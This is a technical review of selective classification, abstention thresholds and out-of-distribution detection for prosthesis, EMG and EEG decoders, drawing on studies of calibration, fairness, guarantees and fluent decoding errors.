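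A decoder can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for deciding when to abstain. If it gives every guess a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time, it is calibrated, but any threshold will accept either all its guesses or none. Another decoder might give 0.99 to all its correct guesses and 0.98 to all its wrong ones. This decoder is badly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.985 would reject every wrong guess.

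Many recalibration methods stretch or compress the scores without changing their order. Rabanser and Papernot point out that these methods cannot change the risk-coverage curve, because the most confident 80% of guesses, for example, are the same as before. Temperature scaling, the most widely used method, divides the network's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. This can reorder guesses slightly when there are more than two classes. In the CIFAR-100 tests, temperature scaling greatly improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged. Histogram binning, which gives every guess in a range the same score, can make selection worse because the choice among tied guesses is effectively random.

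If a designer reads the threshold off a measured risk-coverage curve, the classifier's scores only need to rank its predictions correctly by how likely they are to be right. The scores must be calibrated probabilities if the designer instead computes the threshold from how bad each kind of error is, as F/(F + M). They must also be calibrated if the threshold should rise when the hand is holding something hot, because measuring a separate curve for every object is impractical.

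### Thresholds, trained rejectors and deferral

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes a way to choose the threshold after training the decoder. Unlike Chow's rule, it does not require the designer to set a penalty for abstaining. The designer sets a maximum selective risk and looks for the rule with the highest coverage that stays within it. If the maximum were 5% in the earlier example, the threshold with 80% coverage would qualify.

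A designer can also train the predictor and the rejector together, as in SelectiveNet. The network can then concentrate on the inputs it will accept, instead of learning to answer everything and discarding some answers later.

Both approaches still need a way to handle the rejected input, and one option is to pass it to a stronger model. In *When in Doubt, Summon the Titans*, Rawat, Zaheer and colleagues (2021) trained a small network to answer easy inputs and to have a low margin on hard ones. The hard inputs then went to a large network. On a set of photographs, the pair matched the large network's accuracy with 45% less computation. Rawat and colleagues suggest running the small network on a device and the large one in the cloud.

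A prosthesis could do something similar with a small decoder in the socket and a larger one on the wearer's phone, if the connection were fast enough. This would help when the small decoder is too simple for the task, but not much when a signal fits grip and twist equally well, since both decoders would receive the same ambiguous recording.

The other option is to defer to a person. Researchers have mostly evaluated this in simulations, which assume that people decide as they would have without the machine. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians. The clinicians read the records of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat them for pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. In some cases they worked alone, in others they saw all of a model's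 predictions, and in others they saw only some, with a message that the model deferred to the clinician on the rest.

The results below are for the conditions that the selective version withheld. The experimenters knew the true diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones to make the test more realistic.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Unnecessary treatments | Missed treatments |
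|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Model's predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Model's predictions withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatments back to their original level, but missed treatments stayed about 11 percentage points above their own original level. Some clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, even though everyone in that group had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had not used such tools before and by 2 points among those who had, although the experienced clinicians also differed in age and training.

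How a person responds to an abstention is part of the system's performance. With a prosthesis, that person is the wearer, since there is no one else to defer to.

### Comparing systems that abstain

Suppose one decoder has a selective risk of 5% at 80% coverage, and another has 4% at 50% coverage. The second is not necessarily better, since it answers far less often. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), a paper on language models, criticizes the measures common in earlier work on these grounds and argues for comparing risk at the same coverage.

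The area under the risk-coverage curve combines all levels of coverage in one number, including levels that nobody would use, such as those at which a hand ignores nine commands in ten. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports a case in which the area and the risk at a fixed coverage ranked methods differently. A method can have the better area because it does well at 50–70% coverage, but still be worse at the 80% coverage at which someone plans to run it. A designer with a fixed error limit might prefer to compare coverage at that limit, as *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) does for software that identifies molecules.

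When the costs are known, a utility score can combine risk and coverage. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses

U = ((1 − t)C − tE)/N

where C is the number of correct answers, E the number of errors, N the number of inputs, and t the probability of being right at which answering is only just worthwhile. If a false action is nine times as bad as a missed one, t is 0.9. The decoder in the earlier example then scores (0.1 × 900 − 0.9 × 100)/1,000 = 0 without rejection, which is no better than leaving the device switched off. With rejection, it scores (0.1 × 760 − 0.9 × 40)/1,000 = 0.04. At t = 0.7, it scores 0.20 either way, because 0.7/0.3 is the break-even cost ratio of about 2.3. A device that always abstains has a utility of zero, and its selective risk is undefined, because it has no accepted inputs.

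Like Chow's rule, these measures need adapting for a device that is idle for much of the day. Suppose a command is present in only 1% of windows, and the evaluation counts "no movement" as an answer. A decoder that always outputs "no movement" would then have 100% coverage and a selective risk of 1%, even though it never carries out a command. Measuring coverage on attempted commands, and separately counting false actions per hour in the idle state, would be more informative.

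### Unequal abstention

A threshold can also raise average accuracy while lowering it for some groups of people. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained standard classifiers on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and texts, each containing a misleading shortcut. One task was to find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this fluid with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube instead. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, who may still need a diagnosis.

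Raising the threshold improved average accuracy in all five datasets, but it did not always help the group with the lowest accuracy. When the task was to identify hair colour in photographs, that group's accuracy fell as the classifier abstained more. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, answering only half the cases instead of all of them raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%.

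Abstention can reduce accuracy on the guesses that remain. When there are two classes, the least confident guesses are right about half the time. Suppose a threshold removes 10 correct and 10 wrong guesses from each of two groups of 100. In a group that started with 80 correct guesses, 70 of the remaining 80 are correct, so accuracy rises from 80% to 87.5%. In a group that started with 40 correct guesses, 30 of the remaining 80 are correct, so accuracy falls from 40% to 37.5%. Jones and colleagues prove a general version of this result for symmetric distributions of confidence that meet a condition on their shape.

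Their remedy is to train the classifier to minimize its error on whichever group is doing worst. Once the classifier was similarly accurate across groups without abstaining, raising the threshold helped every group. This training needs data with group labels, which developers often lack. Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, instead adjust a trained classifier so that it meets limits on both disparity and abstention. They found that a moderate amount of abstention removed the usual trade-off between accuracy and fairness. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) still reports a trade-off. In an income-prediction task, abstaining on uncertain cases raised accuracy from 78% to 83% but reduced fairness, whereas a rule that also took fairness into account reached 80%.

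Users of a device also care how often it ignores them, so equal accuracy would not be enough. Jones and colleagues left unequal coverage to later research. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) studied it in *The Margin Knows the Background*, using image classifiers that apply one threshold to all images. Their first dataset shows water birds and land birds against matching or mismatched backgrounds. At a target coverage of 80%, the margin score left the worst-covered group 13 to 22 percentage points below average coverage, depending on the classifier. Scoring by the largest raw output instead reduced the gap to between 4 and 6 points, but raised the overall error rate by about 2 points.

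The same change helped much less on a second collection, of 60 kinds of object in six settings. Error in the worst setting rose by 5 to 7 points, and one classifier did no better with the change than with random noise added to its margin score. Noise is a useful comparison because it also evens out coverage, by making the rejections less informative. Sahoo and colleagues therefore recommend reporting coverage and risk together for each group. The groups in this study were photographic backgrounds, so the figures do not show how coverage would vary among people.

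Uneven coverage may also reflect differences in how difficult the cases are. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), software that predicts students' answers abstained on 19–22% of cases for every gender, but on 15–18% for younger year groups and 22–29% for older ones. According to the paper, this was not unfair, since the software abstained no more often than the difficulty of each group's cases would suggest.

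Among wearable devices, the concern applies most directly to Kaifosh and Reardon's wristband, which uses one network and one threshold for everyone. A prosthesis decoder calibrated for a single wearer can't perform unequally across groups of people, but it could perform unequally across arm positions. A prosthetic hand that works well at a desk might fail to respond, or make the wrong movement with high confidence, whenever the wearer reaches for a high shelf.

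### Guarantees and the data they need

A measured selective risk describes past decisions. Several methods try to turn it into a promise about future ones.

El-Yaniv and Wiener studied the strictest guarantee, that a classifier is never wrong when it answers. Their method considers all the rules in a chosen family that fit all the training data, and answers only when those rules all give the same label. If the true rule belongs to the family and the data contain no noise, the true rule is one of them, so the answer must be right.

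Suppose a hand should close when muscle activity exceeds some unknown level. In training, the wearer was resting at readings of 2, 3 and 5 and gripping at 8 and 9. Any level between 5 and 8 fits these data. The device can safely treat a reading of 4 as rest and a reading of 10 as a grip, but it must abstain at 6.

With a finite family of rules, the share of inputs the method might reject shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. With an infinite family, such as all straight-line boundaries, El-Yaniv and Wiener describe a worst case in which avoiding every error means rejecting every input. They show that with more ordinary data, such as points in bell-shaped clusters, the method can answer a useful share of inputs.

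Muscle signals do not meet the method's conditions, because a reading of 7 might come from a grip in one minute and a stray contraction in the next, and then no level fits the data perfectly. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, extended the theory to noisy data, but they guarantee only that the classifier will do as well as the best rule in the family on the inputs it accepts. The exact method takes too much computation, so they use an approximation.

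The method in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) allows some errors but limits their rate. It takes a trained network, labelled examples, a maximum error rate and an acceptable probability that the true error rate will exceed that maximum. It tries a confidence threshold, counts the errors among the accepted examples and calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be. If that figure is below the maximum, it tries a looser threshold, and otherwise a stricter one. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the method could guarantee an error rate of 2% with 99.9% probability while answering for almost 60% of the images. An answer counted as wrong only if the correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses. A prosthesis faces a harder test because it has to choose one movement.

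Guarantees like this require a lot of data. A decoder with a true selective risk of 1% would make 300 accepted decisions without an error only about 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so about 300 error-free decisions are enough to claim with 95% confidence that the risk is at most 1%. A single error raises the requirement to 473 decisions, and a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 decisions without an error. Even a decoder with a true risk of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass the 300-decision test only 22% of the time.

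At 80% coverage, it takes about 375 attempts to collect 300 accepted decisions. At one attempt every five seconds, the wearer would need half an hour to produce a single figure for all commands combined. The calibration session for Resnik and colleagues' prosthesis produced about 600 overlapping windows of signal, but from only ten separate attempts. Even if the decoder got ten new attempts right, the true error rate could be as high as 26%. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) advises against interpreting risk estimates based on fewer than 50 accepted predictions, and even 50 without an error would be compatible with a risk of nearly 6%.

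Conformal abstention is a related approach that makes no assumptions about how the classifier works. In one version, the designer takes n labelled calibration examples and picks the lowest threshold at which

(wrong answers accepted + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the error rate to allow. With 1,000 examples and α = 5%, the threshold may let through up to 49 wrong answers. The promise holds on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too loose.

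The error rate in this formula is a share of all inputs, including those on which the system abstains. The decoder in the earlier example made 40 errors in 1,000 inputs, so its error rate is 4%, although its selective risk is 5%. A device that accepted only 2% of commands and got all of them wrong would have an error rate of 2% but a selective risk of 100%. Someone relying on a conformal guarantee for a prosthesis should check which of these two rates it limits.

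### When the inputs change

Except for the worst-case theory, these guarantees assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration data. Unfamiliar inputs break this assumption. Suppose a device accepts 800 of 1,000 familiar signals and gets 8 wrong, for a selective risk of 1%. In daily use, it also receives 50 signals from scratches and sneezes, and half of them pass the threshold. All 25 are errors, so the risk rises to 33/825, or 4%. Coverage falls only from 80% to about 79%, so monitoring coverage would not reveal that the error rate has quadrupled.

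Requiring every rule to agree does not solve the problem either. If a sneeze produces a muscle reading of 12, every rule with a threshold between 5 and 8 classifies it as a grip, and the hand closes.

Rabanser and Papernot tested several classifiers on changed inputs, including artificially degraded photographs and tissue images from a hospital not included in the training data. The classifiers fell further below the ideal curve as the changes grew larger. They were often confident in wrong guesses, so rejecting the least confident guesses no longer removed most of the errors.

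Whether a threshold still helps depends partly on what the confidence score measures. Doku distinguishes between uncertainty caused by missing data and uncertainty caused by a changed context. When a system had to predict film ratings for new viewers, abstaining on the films with the fewest ratings steadily reduced its typical error, from 1.057 stars to 1.012 at 25% abstention. On ratings from a later period, the same kind of score reduced the error from 1.027 to 1.021 at 10% abstention, but at 25% the error was 1.035, worse than with no abstention. The score measured how much data the system had, which was a poor guide to whether tastes had changed. Disagreement among five models worked better, reducing the error from 1.024 to 1.001.

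Doku advises sorting held-out data into bands by confidence and checking that accuracy rises from each band to the next. In a test on hospital records, accuracy rose from 23% in the lowest of five bands to 94% in the highest, although the highest band contained only about 2% of the cases. For a prosthesis, the held-out data should come from another day, after the wearer has taken the socket off and put it back on. A classifier could pass the check on data from the original sitting without being tested on slipped electrodes.

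Another response is to keep adjusting the threshold while the system is in use. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, developed a method for language models that needs only a thumbs up or thumbs down after each answer. It keeps a weight for each of many thresholds. For every question, it picks a threshold at random according to these weights, answers or abstains, and then reduces the weights of thresholds that led to errors or needless abstention.

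One reaction provides information about many thresholds. If an answer has a confidence of 0.8, every threshold up to 0.8 would have let it through, so a thumbs down counts against all of them. An abstention shows only that every threshold above the answer's confidence would also have blocked it, not whether the answer would have been right.

Lee and colleagues' method guarantees a limit on errors even if the questions change in an arbitrary or hostile way. The expected number of errors beyond the allowed share of answers grows at most with the square root of the number of questions, so the permitted excess per question shrinks over time. In tests that included sudden changes of topic and hostile users, the method kept the error rate under control while still answering a reasonable share of questions.

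A prosthesis could perhaps treat a quick reversal of a movement as a sign that the movement was wrong. But the guarantee applies over the long run, and the method learns from errors that have already happened. To prevent the first error, such as a sneeze closing the hand around somebody's fingers, the device would have to recognise the signal as unfamiliar before acting on it.

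## Recognising unfamiliar signals

The argument for inaction by default depends on devices being able to recognise signals unlike their training data. Researchers usually test this ability by training a decoder on some movements, giving it signals from a different movement and checking whether its uncertainty rises. It often does, but in most tests on brain signals the rise is too small to stop most unfamiliar inputs.

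### Noise and lack of training

Statisticians call uncertainty due to noise "aleatoric" and uncertainty due to lack of training "epistemic". Unfamiliar inputs should raise epistemic uncertainty, so a device that could measure it separately would have a good way to detect them.

The usual way to separate them is to compare several versions of the same decoder. Suppose two versions each give "left hand" and "right hand" a probability of 50%. They agree that the signal is ambiguous. Now suppose one version gives "left hand" 99% and the other gives "right hand" 99%. The average is again 50% each, but this time each version is sure of its answer and they disagree, which suggests that the training data did not settle how to classify such a signal. Entropy, the measure of how evenly probability is spread over the options, captures the difference:

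Total uncertainty = entropy of the averaged probabilities

Uncertainty due to noise = average of each version's own entropy

Uncertainty due to lack of training = total − noise

Total uncertainty is 0.69 in both cases. In the first, all of it is due to noise. In the second, each version's own entropy is only 0.06, so about 0.64 is due to lack of training.

Manivannan, de Jong and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Cross-Subject Motor Imagery Classification*, tested whether this works on EEG from nine people who imagined moving the left hand, the right hand, both feet or the tongue. They trained decoders on data from eight people, then tested the decoders on held-out data from those eight and on data from the ninth. An ensemble of ten networks was right 73% of the time for the people it was trained on and 59% for the new person. Lack of training on the new person's data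 must explain much of that drop, so the third measure should have been good at picking out the wrong guesses.

Manivannan and colleagues calculated the chance that a random wrong guess gets a higher uncertainty score than a random right one. On new people, this was 0.67 for the ensemble's total uncertainty but only 0.64 for the part due to lack of training. A single ordinary network, which doesn't separate out that part, also scored 0.67.

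Noise makes the separation difficult partly because it raises the uncertainty of familiar signals towards the maximum. With two possible commands, total entropy cannot exceed 0.69, so if a noisy but familiar window of EEG scores 0.6, an unfamiliar one can score only slightly higher. Photographs of cats and dogs, by contrast, are mostly clear, so a classifier gives them low uncertainty and a photograph of a lorry can stand out. Mulder and colleagues found that, for many people, familiar imagined movements produced more uncertainty than unfamiliar ones.

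### How the detectors work

A detector scores how unfamiliar each window of signal looks, and the device rejects windows that score above a threshold. The designer can set the threshold using only familiar recordings, for example at the level that rejects 10% of them. The simplest score comes from softmax, the standard formula for converting a network's raw outputs into probabilities. The score is higher when the probabilities are spread over several commands.

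MC Dropout makes many versions of a decoder from one network. Designers often train networks with dropout, which switches off a random selection of units for each example so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. After training, all the units normally stay on. With MC Dropout, the device instead sends the same window through the network repeatedly, with different units off each time. Mulder and colleagues' tests used 50 passes. The device then averages the probabilities and calculates the entropy of the average. The answers should be much the same on every pass for a familiar signal but vary for an unfamiliar one. An ensemble works similarly but uses separately trained networks, five of them in these tests.

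Both methods depend on disagreement, and versions trained on the same data may agree about something none of them has encountered. Energy scores address this by using the raw outputs before softmax turns them into probabilities. If the raw outputs are z₁ to zₙ, the energy is

E = −log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

The gesture decoder described earlier gave the same 0.91 confidence to a normal window, at distances 1, 4 and 4 from three known gestures, and a strange one, at distances 11, 14 and 14. If we take the negative distances as raw outputs, the two windows have energies of about 0.9 and 10.9. The energies differ by the extra 10 in each of the strange window's distances, which cancelled out of the probabilities.

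Density scores use the features that a network computes just before its final layer. The designer fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each trained class, and the device rejects a window whose features have low density under every distribution. Distance scores make no assumption about the distributions' shape. One method measures how far the window's features are from a learned centre for each class. Another stores the features of every training example and measures the distance to the tenth nearest, for example.

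These methods can reject a signal even when every version of the decoder would classify it the same way. But they only work if the features differ between familiar and unfamiliar signals. A network that learns to distinguish the left hand from the right isn't trained to keep information about the tongue, so the features of an imagined tongue movement may closely resemble those of an imagined hand movement.

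### Leaving out one movement

Mulder and colleagues compared seven detectors on three public EEG datasets, each with four classes. In the first, nine people imagined moving the left hand, the right hand, the feet or the tongue. In the second, twelve people tapped the fingers of one hand, clenched their toes or rested. In the third, 62 people imagined opening and closing the left hand, the right hand or both, or rested.

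For each person, the team trained a network on three of the four classes and tested it on all four, with half the test signals coming from the class left out of training. They repeated this, leaving out each class in turn. The results are median AUROCs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

| Detector | 9 people, imagined | 12 people, executed | 62 people, imagined |
|---|---|---|---|
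| MC Dropout | 0.597 | 0.737 | 0.679 |
| Ensemble | 0.542 | 0.580 | 0.686 |
| Softmax | 0.547 | 0.545 | 0.665 |
| Energy | 0.530 | 0.543 | 0.673 |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 0.538 | 0.499 | 0.632 |
| Feature density | 0.519 | 0.504 | 0.489 |
| Distance to class centres | 0.509 | 0.499 | 0.472 |

MC Dropout did best on average, and Mulder and colleagues recommend it along with ensembles. But its lead comes mainly from the twelve people who actually moved. On the largest dataset, the ensemble was slightly ahead, and 50 passes through the network improved on plain softmax by only 0.014. Scores below 0.5 mean that the detector usually rated familiar signals as stranger than unfamiliar ones, so a threshold would reject the user's intended commands more often than the signals it was meant to stop.

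The team also tried ReAct, a technique that caps unusually strong activity inside the network. It helps with photographs because unfamiliar pictures tend to produce stronger activity than familiar ones. With EEG, familiar signals often produced the stronger activity, and ReAct did not reliably help.

In the 62-person dataset, rest and movements of both hands were easier to recognise as unfamiliar than movements of one hand. Mulder and colleagues point out that left- and right-hand signals are roughly mirror images, while moving both hands produces about twice the activity and resting produces little.

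Decoders that classified familiar movements well were usually better at detecting unfamiliar ones. For MC Dropout, the rank correlation between the two abilities was 0.83 on the 62-person dataset, where 1 would be an exact match, and 0.56 and 0.43 on the smaller datasets. But the density and class-centre methods showed no clear relationship. Mulder and colleagues infer that detection will improve as decoders do. The correlation also means that people whose signals are hard to decode get the least protection from false actions, although they are likely to need it most.

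Better classification may not be enough to detect unfamiliar movements, though. The networks classified the twelve-person dataset best, with an AUROC of 0.958 on the trained classes compared with 0.912 for the 62-person dataset. Yet softmax detected unfamiliar movements much less well in that dataset, at 0.545 compared with 0.665. Mulder and colleagues suggest that some of the 128 electrodes in the twelve-person recordings added noise, and that the 62-person dataset helped by providing more examples per person (450 per class instead of 120).

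### Rest, tasks and change over time

Liu, Li and colleagues use two stages in their interface. A first network classifies each two-second window of EEG as rest or task. If the window is classified as rest, the device does nothing. If it is classified as a task, a second network chooses between imagined left- and right-hand movements, and a detector accepts or rejects that choice. They keep the stages separate because unfamiliar activity differs from rest. For example, someone silently rehearsing a sentence may produce brain activity that looks like a task but matches no command.

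The gate was right about 81% of the time on the nine-person dataset that Mulder and colleagues also used, and 80% of the time on another dataset of four people. It recognised imagined movement more reliably when the movement filled more of the window, so a faster response would mean more mistakes. Liu and colleagues also excluded windows from the half second after each imagined movement, when the signal is between task and rest, but a device in use would have to classify those windows too.

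If the gate misclassified 20% of rest windows, it would pass 5,760 of the 28,800 windows in an idle hour to the second stage. The detector's tests used only imagined movements, so they do not show how many of those windows it would stop.

The detector adds three scores, after putting them on a common scale. Two are an energy score and a feature-density score, which combines the distance to the nearest class centre with the distance to nearby training examples. The third measures how abruptly the features change:

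change = size of (fₜ − 2fₜ₋₁ + fₜ₋₂)

Here fₜ stands for the features of the current window, and fₜ₋₁ and fₜ₋₂ for those of the two windows before it. If a feature goes from 3 to 4 to 5, the change is 5 − 8 + 3 = 0. If it goes from 3 to 4 to 9, the change is 9 − 8 + 3 = 4. Neighbouring windows share most of their signal, so the features of a familiar movement should vary smoothly. Liu and colleagues expect more abrupt changes from unfamiliar movements, because the network has not learned stable features for them.

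For the nine-person dataset, they treated imagined movements of the feet and tongue as unfamiliar. For the four-person dataset, they used the feet alone. The average AUROCs were:

| Score | 9 people | 4 people |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.504 | 0.561 |
| Energy alone | 0.501 | 0.538 |
| Feature density alone | 0.690 | 0.814 |
| Change over time alone | 0.677 | 0.787 |
| All three scores combined | 0.699 | 0.857 |

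Ordinary confidence was useless for recognising unfamiliar signals in the nine-person dataset. The combined detector did much better, but feature density alone was almost as good there. Individual results ranged from 0.506 to 0.920 in that dataset and from 0.701 to 0.943 in the four-person dataset, so at least one person would have had almost no protection.

Feature density scored 0.690 in Liu and colleagues' tests but only 0.519 in Mulder and colleagues' tests on the same nine people. The two teams used different networks and calculated density differently, but the choice of unfamiliar movement probably also matters. Liu and colleagues always trained on the hands and tested on other parts of the body, while Mulder and colleagues sometimes left out one hand while training on the other, which is a harder test.

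A detector can also be consistently wrong. DICE, a method that ignores the less informative connections in a network, averaged 0.241 on the four-person dataset. Reversing its scores would have raised its average to 0.759, but a designer would need recordings of unfamiliar signals to know that the scores should be reversed.

Neither study shows how a detector would perform in daily use. Liu and colleagues replayed existing recordings as if they were live, so the participants had no chance to get tired of the interface or to change their behaviour when it didn't respond. The unfamiliar signals were imagined movements that an experimenter had asked for, while real ones include coughs, worries and conversations. A cough might be easier to detect than an imagined tongue movement, because it produces large electrical disturbances at the scalp, but a passing thought about moving the other hand might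 be harder.

A more natural way to choose the unfamiliar classes is to use ones for which training data really are scarce. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) sets out a test in which the known classes are four types of epileptic seizure, each with recordings from at least 12 people, and the unknown classes are four rarer types.

### What an AUROC means in use

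AUROC combines every possible threshold, but a device has to use one. To see what the scores mean in practice, suppose the designer sets the threshold to reject 10% of familiar signals. Suppose also that the uncertainty scores of familiar and unfamiliar signals form two bell curves of the same width. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is then

d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share of a standard bell curve into the point below which that share lies. For an AUROC of 0.737, the centres are 0.90 standard deviations apart. A threshold that rejects 10% of familiar signals is 1.28 above the centre of the familiar curve, so it is 0.38 above the centre of the unfamiliar one. About 35% of unfamiliar signals score higher than that.

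| AUROC | Result | Unfamiliar signals caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Guessing | 10% |
| 0.597 | MC Dropout, 9 people | About 17% |
| 0.679 | MC Dropout, 62 people | About 27% |
| 0.699 | Liu and colleagues, 9 people | About 29% |
| 0.737 | MC Dropout, 12 people who moved | About 35% |
| 0.857 | Liu and colleagues, 4 people | About 59% |

A detector would need an AUROC of about 0.965 to catch 90% of unfamiliar signals at the same threshold. The percentages are rough because real scores may not follow bell curves.

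Even a weak detector can be useful. Suppose a missed action does one unit of harm and a false action does nine, the decoder gets every familiar command right, and every unfamiliar signal it accepts causes a false action. Rejecting 10% of familiar commands adds 0.1 units of harm per command. Catching 35% of unfamiliar signals prevents 0.35 × 9 = 3.15 units per unfamiliar signal, so the detector is worthwhile if the user produces more than one unfamiliar signal for every 32 commands. If it catches only 17%, the break-even rate is about one for every 15. Someone who wears a prosthesis all day could easily exceed both rates. But the device would still act on 65% of unfamiliar signals at the higher detection rate and 83% at the lower one.

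Frequent updates also give a device more chances to act on a disturbance by mistake. In Liu and colleagues' interface, a one-second disturbance affects at least eight successive windows, and accepting any one of them could start a movement. If the detector had an independent 59% chance of catching each window, it would catch all eight only 1.5% of the time. The true figure would be higher because overlapping windows tend to get similar scores, but the risk of missing one is another reason to require several accepted windows in a row before acting.

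### Gestures outside the trained set

Muscle signals are stronger than EEG, so unfamiliar ones might seem easier to detect. Eddy, Campbell and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Big data in myoelectric control* with an eight-electrode armband. They trained a network on recordings of 306 people resting, opening or closing the hand, bending the wrist either way, or double-tapping finger and thumb. The network recognised these six classes with about 93% accuracy in 306 other people. The team then gave it four gestures it had not learned (pointing, a thumbs up, a finger snap and a finger gun), recorded from a separate group of 14 people.

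The network gave a confidence above 99.9% to 85% of these unfamiliar gestures and to 97.3% of familiar ones. Raising the threshold to 99.99% rejected 4.4% of familiar gestures and improved accuracy on the rest from 92.6% to 94.5%, but it rejected only 23.0% of unfamiliar ones. That threshold is extreme because, if the confidence scores were real probabilities, it would be appropriate only if a false action were 9,999 times as bad as a missed one.

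On the bell-curve assumption, Eddy and colleagues' result corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.75, similar to the better results for EEG. They warn that someone out for a run might accidentally answer a phone call. They also say everyday use could be easier than the test, because the test gestures were deliberate, whereas unintended muscle activity may be subtler and easier to reject, and because users could learn to avoid gestures that cause trouble. A distinctive wake gesture, like the phrase that activates a voice assistant, would also help but would slow each command.

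Later studies have tried other detectors. *Robustness-enhanced Myoelectric Control with GAN-based Open-set Recognition* (2024) trains one network to generate artificial examples and another to distinguish them from real ones, then uses the second to screen new muscle signals. The paper reports 97.6% accuracy on known actions and a 23.6% improvement in the error rate after rejecting unknown ones. This is encouraging, but the error rate depends on how many unknown actions the test includes, so we cannot tell from it what share of them the detector caught.

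Iwai and Wang (2026), in *A Study on Rejecting Non-Target and Misclassified Motions*, used two strips of film that sense how the forearm changes shape as muscles contract. Nine people made six trained movements of the hand and wrist, and some also made two untrained ones, bending the wrist towards the thumb or the little finger. The first of three detectors rejected movements that gave a neural network high entropy. The second drew a boundary around the training data and rejected anything outside it. The third used six yes-or-no classifiers, one per trained movement, and rejected any signal that did not get exactly one "yes".

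The detectors rejected different shares of intended movements, so their raw results are hard to compare. The last column of this table uses the bell-curve assumption to estimate what each would catch if it rejected 10% of intended movements.

| Detector | Untrained wrist movements rejected | Intended movements rejected | Estimated catch at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| High entropy | 71.7% | 32.3% | 40% |
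| Boundary around training data | 44.9% | 28.7% | 20% |
| Exactly one "yes" | 42.7% | 14.5% | 34% |

The entropy method appears to outperform the third method largely because it rejects more movements of every kind, including intended ones. Iwai and Wang prefer the third method because a hand that ignores almost a third of intended movements would be frustrating to use. The ranking also depends on the kind of unfamiliar signal. When participants bent their elbows, the boundary method rejected the most movements (73.5%), while the third method rejected only 35.5%.

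*Confidence-gated temporal voting for EMG-based prosthetic arm control* (Shinde, Shete and Mehendale, 2026) compared several kinds of unfamiliar muscle signal. The team recorded 13 people without amputations opening the hand, closing it and bending the wrist, and trained a random forest, which averages the outputs of 100 decision trees. The forest's highest probability distinguished these gestures from rest with an AUROC of 0.842. The AUROC was 0.784 when they moved the sensors two centimetres along the arm, and 0.741 for untrained movements from a public dataset.

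The margin between the top two probabilities did better on all three, at 0.861, 0.812 and 0.768, and it needs almost no extra computation. But rejecting a signal from a moved sensor is a mixed success, because the device avoids a possible wrong movement but fails to carry out a command the person intended.

Shinde and colleagues also report that their threshold rejected 81.5% of the untrained movements and 17.6% of the trained ones. This is hard to reconcile with an AUROC of 0.741, which on the bell-curve assumption would mean rejecting only about half of the untrained movements. They also report that with a threshold loose enough to accept 95% of trained gestures, the device would accept 62.8% of untrained movements.

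### Language models and fluent errors

Some brain-computer interfaces produce words instead of movements. A decoder estimates which sounds, letters or words the person is attempting, and a language model helps choose the final sentence based on which word sequences are common. This corrects many small errors but can also hide that the signal was unfamiliar.

Suppose one sentence is 50 times as common as another. If a person attempts the rarer sentence and the brain signal favours it by 10 to 1, the decoder still favours the common one by 5 to 1, with a probability of 0.83. If the signal is unfamiliar and favours neither sentence, the decoder favours the common one by 50 to 1, with a probability of 0.98. The decoder assigns a higher probability to its choice when the signal contains no useful information than when it contains some, so a threshold on the final probability would more readily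 accept the unfamiliar signal.

The clearest evidence that a model can produce output without reading the signal comes from attempts to turn EEG into text. *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (2024) compares models trained and tested on EEG with models given random noise, and finds similar scores. Many earlier evaluations had used teacher forcing, in which the model receives the correct previous word before predicting the next one, and this raised scores at least threefold. Without it, the models often began with "He was..." whatever the real sentence was. There was little sign that they were reading the text from the brain.

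According to *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026), several leading systems still depend on teacher forcing because they cannot produce useful text without it. A person using such a device could not supply the correct previous word that teacher forcing requires, because the device is meant to produce that word.

Systems that rebuild speech from brain recordings have produced similar errors. *NeuSpeech* (2024) includes Dutch samples, some of which match the original sentence word for word. But a sentence about a company celebrating its tenth anniversary came out as one about a skinny drunk avoiding a bouncer, and one about a reporter interviewing a tired ballerina became one about pupils walking to school with purple drums. These errors are as fluent as the correct sentences, so a listener could not tell which were wrong. *MindVoice* (2026) reports that difficult recordings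 can produce stock phrases with the wrong meaning. In one example, a sentence about waiting by a little door became "That was very deep."

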